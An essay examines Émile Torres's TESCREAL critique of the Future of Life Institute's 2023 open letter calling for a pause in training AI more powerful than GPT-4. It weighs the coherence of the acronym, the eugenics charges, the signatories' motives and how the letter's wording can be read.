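# Émile Torres's TESCREAL critique of the 2023 AI pause letter

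## The pause letter and Torres's charge against it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The philosopher Émile Torres charged that the letter's sponsors belonged to the same techno-utopian movement that had started the AI race they now wanted to halt. Torres argued that the movement's members feared losing a vast future civilisation in space and had little to say about the people AI companies were already harming.

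Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the movement's outlook TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that they treat as one bundle. Torres's charge combines three claims, which can be judged separately. They are that the seven ideologies really are one thing, that the pause letter expresses it, and that the letter neglected present harms. Someone could think the acronym useless and still find the letter careless about exploited workers, or accept the acronym and still think a pause wise, whatever its sponsors believed.

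### What FLI asked for

The central demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) was that all AI laboratories immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

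FLI did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter or explain how anyone would check that a laboratory had stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, partly addressed the first omission. FLI wrote that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it named no figure. Only a very small pool of companies had the means to train such systems, and FLI wanted other AI research and the use of products already on the market to continue.

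Laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system meeting them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the results. Meanwhile developers would work with policymakers on a longer list:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
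- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

FLI conceded that this would take longer than six months and presented the pause as a way to channel political will. One commenter on *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, guessed six years. FLI's precedent was the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for doing them safely, but the AI laboratories never paused.

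FLI's stated reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. The more distant concerns rested on the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The body of the letter uses the term only once, when citing a statement by OpenAI. In the FAQ, though, FLI said openly that it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, while allowing that it might be wrong.

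Who wrote the letter matters for Torres's charge. FLI says that its staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and that everyone else first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign. A typical signatory's beliefs are therefore weak evidence of what the writers meant.

### Two dates and several totals

Sources give different dates for the letter's release. FLI's page is dated 22 March 2023, while DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) and other news reports give Wednesday 29 March. FLI had circulated the letter under a press embargo, and someone shared it on social media too early, so the week between the two dates was probably the embargo period. By the night of Tuesday 28 March, Daily Nous counted more than 1,100 names. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder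 Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, gave the same total the next morning.

The later signature totals look odd. On Friday 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the count at more than 1,800. The same day, Akhil (2023) told subscribers to the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that over 30,000 people had signed. But the Future of Life Institute's PDF of the letter, dated 5 May, has 27,565 signatures, fewer than the newsletter had announced five weeks earlier. By August 2026 the web page showed 31,810.

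Vetting is the likely explanation. Pranksters had added Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the list before the embargo lifted. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that FLI's Anthony Aguirre, when asked about the two names, said that both were fake and that FLI had removed them. Altman's name then came back, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared too. FLI posted a notice that it was still collecting signatures but wouldn't display new ones until its checks caught up. The early figure of 1,100 is therefore the number of names on display, and 30,000 is probably the number of people who had filled in the form. Most of the growth seems to have happened within days.

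The prominent signatories FLI kept on the list include Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

### FLI and the idea of existential risk

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the researchers Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI describes its purpose as steering transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. It gives research grants, holds conferences and lobbies governments. Its concerns also include nuclear weapons, biotechnology and autonomous weapons.

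The aims that Daily Nous quoted from FLI in 2023 include reducing "existential risk", which ordinarily means the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential. People disagree about what that potential consists of. Torres's Truthdig article *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* defines an existential risk much more specifically, as any event that would permanently prevent a techno-utopian world in space, full of "astronomical" amounts of value. On that definition, anyone who works to reduce existential risk is working for utopia, whether or not they would describe it that way. On the ordinary definition, the work could also be done by someone who simply doesn't want everybody to die and has no view about space. A good part of Torres's case against FLI depends on which definition its staff had in mind.

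### Torres's break with longtermism

Torres spent about a decade inside the circles they now criticise. They attended longtermist conferences, gave talks at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and published dozens of articles and a book defending the general view. In Truthdig, Torres describes their former self as a "true believer".

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time or, in stronger versions, the top priority. It emerged in the early 2010s from Effective Altruism, a movement whose key idea, as Torres puts it in Population Balance's *Highway to Hell*, is to use science and reason to work out how to do the most good. Humanity might survive for another billion years on Earth, and vastly longer if it spreads into space, so nearly all the people who could ever exist have yet to be born. Effective altruists who want to help as many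 people as possible may therefore focus on the far future, where most of those people seem to be.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, put numbers on this. He concluded that if there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or 10²⁰ lives. (Multiplying 10⁵⁰ expected lives by a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ gives a larger figure, 10³⁰.) Almost any present sacrifice then looks small beside a tiny reduction in existential risk.

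Torres began to worry about this reasoning in 2018, when reading *Here Be Dragons* by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström imagines the CIA telling an American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's sums literally might decide to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström, whom Torres described as broadly sympathetic to longtermism, shared this worry about the arithmetic but still signed the pause letter in 2023.

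A few days before Christmas 2019, Torres wrote on social media that wide acceptance of longtermism would end in catastrophe. Longer criticism followed in 2021, when Current Affairs published Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*. It opens with a remark Tallinn made to an interviewer, that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. Torres was already arguing with one of FLI's founders about existential risk, FLI's central concept, some twenty months before the letter.

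Later that year, Torres's Aeon essay *Against longtermism* called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". It argued that an ideology that puts humanity's long-term potential above everything else will tolerate enormous suffering as long as that potential survives. To someone who takes this cosmic view, a climate disaster that cut the population by three-quarters for two thousand years would be a small blip. An employee of the Future of Humanity Institute replied in *Remarks about longtermism* that Torres had greatly overstated the movement's influence and had conflated longtermism with technological utopianism. The second complaint is more serious, since one can care about people in the far future without wanting them to be digital or to live among the stars. The acronym TESCREAL later made the link between longtermism and technological utopianism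 explicit, and Torres now prefers it to "longtermism" because it covers more of the ideas involved.

In January 2023 Torres began a series for the news site Truthdig called *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*. The first essay was about a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a graduate student, made racist claims. Torres had come across the email in 2022. Bostrom apologised for it in January 2023, but Torres considered the apology inadequate.

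### From the acronym to the charge

Torres coined the acronym while writing an academic paper with Gebru on why companies were trying to build AGI, because they kept having to list seven long words. Torres explained the term in a social-media thread on 13 March 2023, nine days before the date on the pause letter and about two weeks before the letter became public. The acronym was therefore not a response to the letter, and it would be unfair to accuse Torres of drawing up the list to catch FLI's signatories. But Torres already had a theory of organisations like FLI before reading the letter, so the letter's text needs to be checked to see whether it fits the theory.

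Torres first commented on the letter within days of its release, speaking to a reporter for Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Torres said that longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, billionaires had believed them, companies had started building what they took to be its precursors, and "suddenly they're freaking out that progress is moving too quickly". Torres added that the letter did not mention social justice or the harm that firms like OpenAI had already done, such as paying very low wages to Kenyan contractors who had screened graphic content for ChatGPT. Torres published more posts that spring.

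Torres (2023) did not publish the full argument until 15 June, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the last article in the Truthdig series. The article adds some history to the sequence. Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, and Musk, who signed the letter, helped start OpenAI. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but holds that profit explains only part of the race. The investments are real and somewhat embarrassing for the sponsors. Still, people who helped start a race may be right that it has become dangerous, and this history alone is not enough to tell whether they are.

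In the same essay, Torres places FLI between the "doomers", who think AGI would probably kill everyone, and the "accelerationists", who want it built fast. FLI holds the "moderate" position that the dangers are real but manageable. According to Torres, all three share a faith that advanced technology will bring about utopia. Torres describes FLI's demand as a pause on "AGI research", which is broader than what FLI had asked for. Only two sentences of the long essay discuss the letter, and nearly all the rest is about the TESCREAL bundle.

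## What TESCREAL means and whether it is one ideology

The acronym lists seven movements in roughly the order in which they appeared, from the late 1980s to the early 2010s. Some are beliefs about the future, and others are closer to communities with a shared method.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, until some become "posthumans". A posthuman could be biological or digital, and might live indefinitely, far exceed human intelligence or have new senses such as echolocation.
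- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Max More founded it on libertarian lines, and its members prized perpetual progress and self-transformation. Few people use the name now.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technological progress will outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI begins to improve itself, and that this "Singularity" will open an age of abundance.
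- Cosmism, in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's modern version, looks forward to humans merging with machines, uploading their minds to computers and eventually re-engineering spacetime.
- Rationalism here has nothing to do with Descartes. It is a community that grew out of LessWrong, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its members try to reason better and make better decisions.
- Effective Altruism, which the philosopher William MacAskill co-founded, tries to work out how to do the most good.
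- Longtermism, the view Torres once defended, puts a high priority on improving the far future.

In Truthdig, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it. Torres treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as varieties of transhumanism. In this account, transhumanists then started Rationalism, Rationalists who turned to ethics produced Effective Altruism, and effective altruists developed longtermism.

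Longtermism matters so much in this picture because it turns the hope for a posthuman future into a duty to bring it about. Transhumanists thought posthuman life would be wonderful, and longtermists estimated how many people might live it. Bostrom's calculations, in which that future population outweighs almost any present sacrifice, also depend on what philosophers call the "total" view. On this view, the universe gets better as the total happiness in it rises, so adding happy people improves it. The milder form of longtermism, which treats the far future as one key priority among others, doesn't include that premise.

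### The case for a bundle

In the thread of 13 March 2023, Torres gave four grounds for grouping the seven ideologies: descent from eugenics, overlapping communities, a shared utopian vision, and influence on AI research. Gebru and Torres made the full case in a paper published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They drew on writings by leading figures, journalists' investigations of money and projects, and scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism.

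In their paper, Gebru and Torres group the properties slightly differently, according to Anuja Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They combine ancestry and community, and describe the shared vision as an eschatology, a doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate. They keep influence and add discriminatory attitudes as a separate property. They therefore make two claims about eugenics, one about where the ideas came from and another about what people in these movements think now.

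There is good evidence that the communities overlap. Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement, and Yudkowsky later hired Goertzel at his Singularity Institute. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) offers a small independent check because it came out before Torres coined the acronym. It reports that six of the seven references in a 2011 work by Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in computer programs, were to people associated with transhumanism or Effective Altruism.

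Torres also has real evidence of influence. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference series that helped DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had earlier worked for Goertzel and given him the term "artificial general intelligence". But Torres goes too far in concluding that nobody can fully explain the race to build superintelligence without all seven ideologies. The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the account ignores other strands in the history of AI. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, already hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, three decades before the Extropians.

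Whether the seven form a single ideology depends on the people and beliefs they share, not on their influence. Geology and accountancy have both shaped the oil industry, but they are separate fields. Torres's favourite example of someone who connects the seven is Bostrom.

Bostrom has ties to six of the seven movements in the acronym. He wrote *Transhumanist Values* in 2003 and has signed up with Alcor, a company that freezes its customers' bodies in the hope of later revival. He belonged to the Extropian movement and sent his racist 1996 email to its mailing list. He writes about the Singularity. He worked with Yudkowsky, and his ideas shaped both Rationalism and Effective Altruism. His *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, is one of longtermism's founding documents. Torres's own list of Bostrom's affiliations omits cosmism, which matters little because Torres considers cosmism nearly identical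 to longtermism without the explicit ethics. But the omission does suggest that the acronym doesn't need cosmism, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

Bostrom shows that one person can hold nearly all of these views and that they fit together, but he is a weaker guide to what other people believe. *Response to Torres the case against longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are right but maintains that newer versions of longtermism escape them, especially the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Torres would answer that Ord also thinks humanity must transform itself radically to fulfil its potential. The newer longtermists may have dropped some of Bostrom's calculations but kept much of the future he wants for humanity.

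### Who counts as a TESCREAList

In the Truthdig essay, Torres defines a TESCREAList in two ways. Near the beginning, it is someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle". Much later, it is "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as examples. The second definition is much broader, since a link could be a belief, a job or a circle of friends.

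In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres set a different condition: a TESCREAList must now endorse a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. These could be enhanced versions of ourselves or AI systems that replace us. Torres adds that Gebru may not share this interpretation. Torres wrote the post in 2025 or later, since it quotes a 2025 book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, and copied it to LessWrong.

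The June 2023 Truthdig essay both includes and excludes some people. One example would be a woman who reads LessWrong, calls herself an effective altruist, gives a tenth of her salary to malaria prevention and thinks that creating posthumans would be a mistake. She passes the links test because she has links to two of the seven ideologies. She fails the posthuman test, and she also fails the definition at the start of the essay, which requires most of the seven. Torres settled the matter in mid-2024 by saying publicly that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count.

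The change also affects which organisations count as TESCREAL. FLI clearly qualifies if links to the TESCREAL movements are enough, because it has founders such as Tallinn. If an organisation must also want a posthuman future, the answer depends on what FLI's leaders want for the distant future.

The posthuman test is an improvement because it is based on what people want instead of whom they know. But it makes Torres's claim that all TESCREALists share "more or less the exact same vision of the future" close to true by definition, since Torres counts only people who want posthumans in the first place. Under the links test, that was a bold factual claim, and the malaria donor would be a counterexample. It is still unclear how many Rationalists, effective altruists and AI developers want posthumans. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, many without using the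 word. One reader of the post guessed 5 to 10 per cent of adults there and under 20 per cent of people at technology companies, but neither Torres nor the reader cites a survey.

A related problem is that Torres uses the acronym both to name the ideologies that explain the race to superintelligence and to identify the people who want posthumans. Effective Altruism belongs among those ideologies because longtermism came out of it, but we can't infer much from that about whether a given effective altruist wants to upload anyone's mind.

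### Real disagreements and small differences

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 article in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan concedes to Torres that people on opposite sides of the AI debate share assumptions. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it to speed up, but Brennan says both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider needs a name for these shared assumptions. Brennan compares the situation to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech.

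Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it, and writes as if holding one of the seven views meant holding the rest. It isn't unusual for an effective altruist to accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism.

Torres replies that this is a misunderstanding, and that they and Gebru have always said the ideologies were distinct. Torres attributes the protests to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of people who have much in common to magnify what divides them. They ask readers to imagine a six-by-four-foot map of ideologies on a wall. The seven look separate up close but merge when seen from across the room, and Torres and Gebru are more than five feet away from them on the map.

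The Truthdig essay describes seven movements separately, and Torres says in it that not every member holds the most radical views. But it also calls them "a single entity extended across time", so Brennan's reading is fair. The map analogy has a problem too, because the right level of detail depends on what one wants to know. Torres opens the later post with an imaginary party whose guests stand for real people. Some want AI to carry human values into space and let living people join it. One wouldn't oppose an AI that slaughtered every human on Earth, as long as this led to worthy successors. Torres treats such disagreements as relatively small variations on one vision. They may be small to a historian of ideas, but they are enormous to anyone deciding which of these guests to trust with an AI company. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment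 researchers, uses the more modest description "distinct but overlapping communities", which the evidence supports.

Brennan also disputes the evidence that the bundle is dangerous. Torres relies heavily on thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting a vast number of people each get a speck in the eye. Brennan answers that analytic philosophers often use repugnant examples to test their principles, and that few people act on the conclusions. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of them, and Brennan admits that this is where the danger lies. But they also talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means rejecting an argument's monstrous conclusion even if they can't say exactly which step was wrong. Torres's best example of actual harm is Bankman-Fried, who took a trading job in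 order to give money away and later committed an enormous fraud. Brennan says the movement condemned him universally. One case can't establish how often such reasoning ends badly, but it does show that the danger isn't only hypothetical.

### A conspiracy theory, or a term of abuse

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes attacked the acronym from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which supports a progressive form of transhumanism. In their essay of 12 June 2023, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argued that Torres and Gebru had linked philosophies with incompatible tenets the way a conspiracy theorist links events. They also thought Torres and Gebru's critique slighted a left-wing tradition of hope in technology. They discussed the subject again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), a podcast episode about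 "bourgeois futurism", an alternative to it, and why anyone should worry about future transhumanism when present technologies need attention.

Torres calls the conspiracy charge "risible". They say the TESCREAL claim describes which ideas produced Silicon Valley's outlook, and that Sennesh and Hughes had only a handful of social-media posts to go on. Torres's Truthdig essay did appear three days after Sennesh and Hughes's, but the Washington Spectator had published an article explaining the term on 1 May, so they had more than social-media posts available. Torres's objection to the charge itself is stronger. The label doesn't fit, because a conspiracy theory normally involves a secret plan and Torres relies on manifestos and books that anyone can read.

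The complaint about left-wing futurism is stronger. In the later post Torres describes the core of the bundle as a "libertarian version of transhumanism", which seems to exclude socialists who want public clinics to extend people's lives. But the posthuman test includes nothing about markets or the state, so a socialist who wants to create posthumans meets it just as a libertarian does. Torres doesn't explain whether anything else would exclude the socialist.

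The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* makes a related objection about guilt by association. It argues that a critic can discredit anything by placing it in an arbitrary set with enough bad things. The seven ideologies share a history, so they are not an arbitrary set. But the objection still applies whenever someone calls a person a TESCREAList instead of answering what that person has said.

Several readers of Torres's later post asked why Torres needed a new word. One proposed "posthumanist". Torres replied that academics already use that word for something quite different, and that people had even called Torres a "critical posthumanist", but accepted that TESCREAL is a strange term that needs explaining. Another reader thought "transhumanism" already fitted perfectly. That word does fit people who want posthumans, but the acronym adds the history of the movements it names.

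That reader suspected that Torres and Gebru had another motive for coining a word, because an established one would be harder to load with accusations. Torres partly concedes the point, writing that seeing TESCREAL as a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate" because they and Gebru introduced it to describe people they regard as "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.) and dangerous". Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter biography in 2023 and later removed it, probably, Torres thinks, because he realised it wasn't a compliment. A word can be both descriptive and hostile, as "robber baron" is. But by Torres's own account TESCREAL was hostile from the start, so when the term appears in an argument, it helps to check whether it is being used to describe people or to condemn them.

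### The charge of eugenics

Much of the hostility comes from the link to eugenics. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. The second arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter human traits within a single generation. Gebru and Torres present the TESCREAL bundle as an example of the second wave.

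Transhumanism has a real historical connection to eugenics. Globaia, in a digest of the 2024 paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957. Julian Huxley, one of the early transhumanists, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The connection is weaker for the movements towards the end of the acronym. Effective Altruists' purchases of bed nets, for example, can be explained without Huxley. Their movement has other origins, notably the philosopher Peter Singer's argument in the 1970s that people in rich countries must give far more to relieve famine.

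Even an unbroken line of intellectual descent wouldn't show what anyone believes today. Galton also gave statisticians regression, and people can use it without sharing his politics. The same method can be applied to Torres and Gebru. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, traces their talk of millenarian religion to theological polemics of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that genealogy is right, Torres and Gebru could still be right about Silicon Valley.

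Torres also argues more directly that transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, known as "liberal eugenics", as well as a descendant of it. The phrase usually refers to enhancement that individuals or parents choose without state compulsion. Whether one accepts the description depends on how broadly one defines eugenics. Transhumanism easily qualifies if the word means any attempt to improve human traits through technology, but the word then no longer implies forced sterilisation or racial hierarchy, which are the reasons most people recoil from it.

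An accusation about present attitudes needs present evidence, and Torres has it for some prominent people. Torres points out that Bostrom apologized for his 1996 email without withdrawing its claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom has also listed among existential risks that less intellectually talented people will have more children, until humanity evolves into a "less brainy but more fertile species". A former effective altruist told Vox that leaders of the movement had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120. This is serious evidence about particular leaders and one reported experiment.

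Gebru and Torres go further in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute Gebru founded. They write that the goal of building AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics and that "as a result" racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build it. Quotations from well-known figures can't establish how common these attitudes are among thousands of people, and even if the movement has roots in eugenics, that doesn't show that eugenics caused them. A survey of members' views, with a comparison group from similar professions, would be much better evidence.

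Other writers have since built on the stronger version. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, describes the bundle as relying on "first-wave eugenicist conceptions of IQ and intelligence". That may be true of Bostrom's worry about birth rates, but not of every idea in the bundle, since a person can buy bed nets or fear that a capable AI system might kill people without ranking human beings by IQ.

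## Whether the letter expresses that ideology

Torres never set out the case against the pause letter step by step, so anyone who wants to test it has to assemble it from the comments in Popular Science and the June 2023 Truthdig essay. Together they contain five premises:

1. The letter's sponsors belong to the TESCREAL movement.
2. The letter's wording reflects the movement's beliefs.
3. A pause is a moderate position within the movement, whose members want to make AGI safe so that they can build it.
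4. The same circle started the race it now wants to slow.
5. Its members fear extinction because they are longtermists, for whom the worst loss would be the people who never came to exist.

The claims about people are easier to establish than those about the letter's meaning. An organisation full of transhumanists could still publish a letter that had nothing to do with transhumanism.

### FLI's people and money

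Torres has good evidence of links between the letter and TESCREAL. Tallinn, who signed the letter, co-founded both FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Bostrom originally sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. In Truthdig, Torres also quotes FLI's stated aim of helping to make the future of life "as awesome as possible", which suggests its founders wanted to do more than avoid disaster.

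Sources disagree about who mainly funded FLI. Torres writes that most of the money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum whom Torres also counts as a TESCREAList, while Reuters called the Musk Foundation the main funder. Torres is probably right, because Musk gave FLI $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, but Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time in 2021. Musk is also clearly sympathetic to the ideology. He shared a paper by Bostrom with the comment that it was likely the most important ever written, and called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". But none of this shows that either donor influenced what FLI wrote in 2023.

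With these links, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) easily passes the looser of Torres's membership tests. The evidence is mixed on the later test, which requires a wish to create posthumans. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, devoted a chapter of his book *Life 3.0* to what life might do with the cosmos over the next billion years and beyond. Yet Torres (2025) acknowledges in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that they borrowed from Tegmark the phrase "digital eugenics", which they use for replacing humanity with supposedly superior digital beings. FLI also now promotes a Pro-Human AI Declaration, dated March 2026, whose backers want AI to amplify human abilities and not to replace people in ever more roles.

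The signatories were a much more varied group than the sponsors. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It also includes the economist Daron Acemoglu, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, the head of Getty Images and the president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

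For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. From 143 emails they got 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line", and another had not read the whole letter.

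They signed anyway because they wanted AI development to slow down and hoped to get the attention of regulators and the public. Some thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power, though a few shared FLI's concern about extinction.

Struckman and Kupiec's study was a course paper, and they admit that its sample was small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed contributed nothing, and those who did may not have been typical. The paper is still good evidence against treating each signature as an endorsement of a worldview, but Torres's charge is mainly about FLI itself.

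### Reading the letter both ways

The phrase in the letter that best fits Torres's interpretation is "digital minds". FLI wrote that laboratories were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could understand or reliably control. Bostrom and other longtermists use similar language for the digital people they think could fill the future. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Popular Science quotes, objected that nobody had developed a digital mind or was in the process of doing so. Her objection is about whether FLI overrated the technology, and someone can mistake a language model for a mind without wanting to upload people. FLI also calls the same systems "unpredictable black-box models", so "minds" may have been only a vivid word for them.

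The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is more awkward for Torres. The letter's other questions are about flooding the world with propaganda, automating even fulfilling jobs and losing control of civilisation, and FLI plainly expected readers to recoil from all these prospects. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres argues that many advocates of the TESCREAL ideologies are set on eliminating our species while claiming to care about human extinction. If FLI shares that goal, it was warning the public against an outcome it wanted.

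Torres could answer that such people use the word "human" unusually. As Torres explains, Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and MacAskill and his fellow longtermist Hilary Greaves apply "human" to any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Someone who uses the word this way can oppose human extinction while welcoming the end of *Homo sapiens*, if something worthy replaces it. On this reading, FLI objected only to our species being replaced by the wrong successors.

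The letter's warning about posthumans could be TESCREAL in disguise, but the text gives little sign of it. FLI contrasts "us" with machines and worries about jobs and democracy, which concern people alive now. This reading also makes Torres's claim very hard to test. If both welcoming posthumans and warning against them count as evidence of TESCREAL, it is hard to imagine what FLI could have written that would count against the claim.

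The letter's next sentences would be better evidence for Torres. FLI wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, and that developers should build powerful AI systems only once we are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. These are conditions on who decides and when. A legislature that felt confident enough could approve the nonhuman minds, and FLI did not say that doing so would be wrong.

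The letter ends with the promise that "humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI". In the Truthdig essay, Torres quotes Altman predicting that humanity will flourish to a degree we probably can't yet visualise, and treats the prediction as typical of the movement's faith in technology. FLI's promise is more modest, because its rewards come from systems that companies had already built, during a "long AI summer" in which society has time to adapt. In the letter, FLI never mentions space, immortality, uploading or future generations, and "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works in the notes.

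The letter's notes contain evidence both for and against Torres's interpretation. In the first, FLI cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* alongside a paper by Bender and Gebru. The last gives examples of technologies that society has paused because they might have catastrophic effects: human cloning, gain-of-function research, eugenics and human germline modification (changing genes that people pass on to their children). A committed transhumanist would be unlikely to present a halt to germline modification as a model. This is the clearest evidence in the letter against Torres's interpretation, though it is only a footnote and whoever wrote it may just have wanted familiar examples.

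The letter's wording suggests that its writers feared losing control of AI and also expected a great deal of good from it. Both a TESCREAList and someone with no interest in posthumans could have written that.

### A pause before building AGI

Torres says that longtermists pioneered AI safety research to ensure that AGI would be a "God" and not a "demon". On this account, a pause lets safety researchers catch up so that development can resume.

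Yudkowsky, whom Torres places among the doomers, refused to sign. He wrote in Time that he respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that FLI had understated the danger and asked for far too little. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. He argued that learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt and so could not learn from it.

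Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would cap the computing power anyone could use and keep lowering the cap. They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later clarified that he was not proposing a nuclear first strike. His dispute with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) fits Torres's picture quite well, because they disagreed about how bad the danger was and how long safety would take. Neither he nor FLI proposed that AGI should never exist.

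In October 2025, Torres returned to this point in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Torres argues that the two men mean everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence soon, a qualification the book's title leaves out. The evidence for this reading is strong. In a 2024 report, MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic" and that it wanted humanity to build them once people knew how to do so safely. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun, though Yudkowsky added that we don't face that choice.

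So the premise is true of MIRI's leaders, and Soares signed the pause letter. But Torres's most alarming quotations come from Yudkowsky, who did not sign it, and neither man speaks for FLI.

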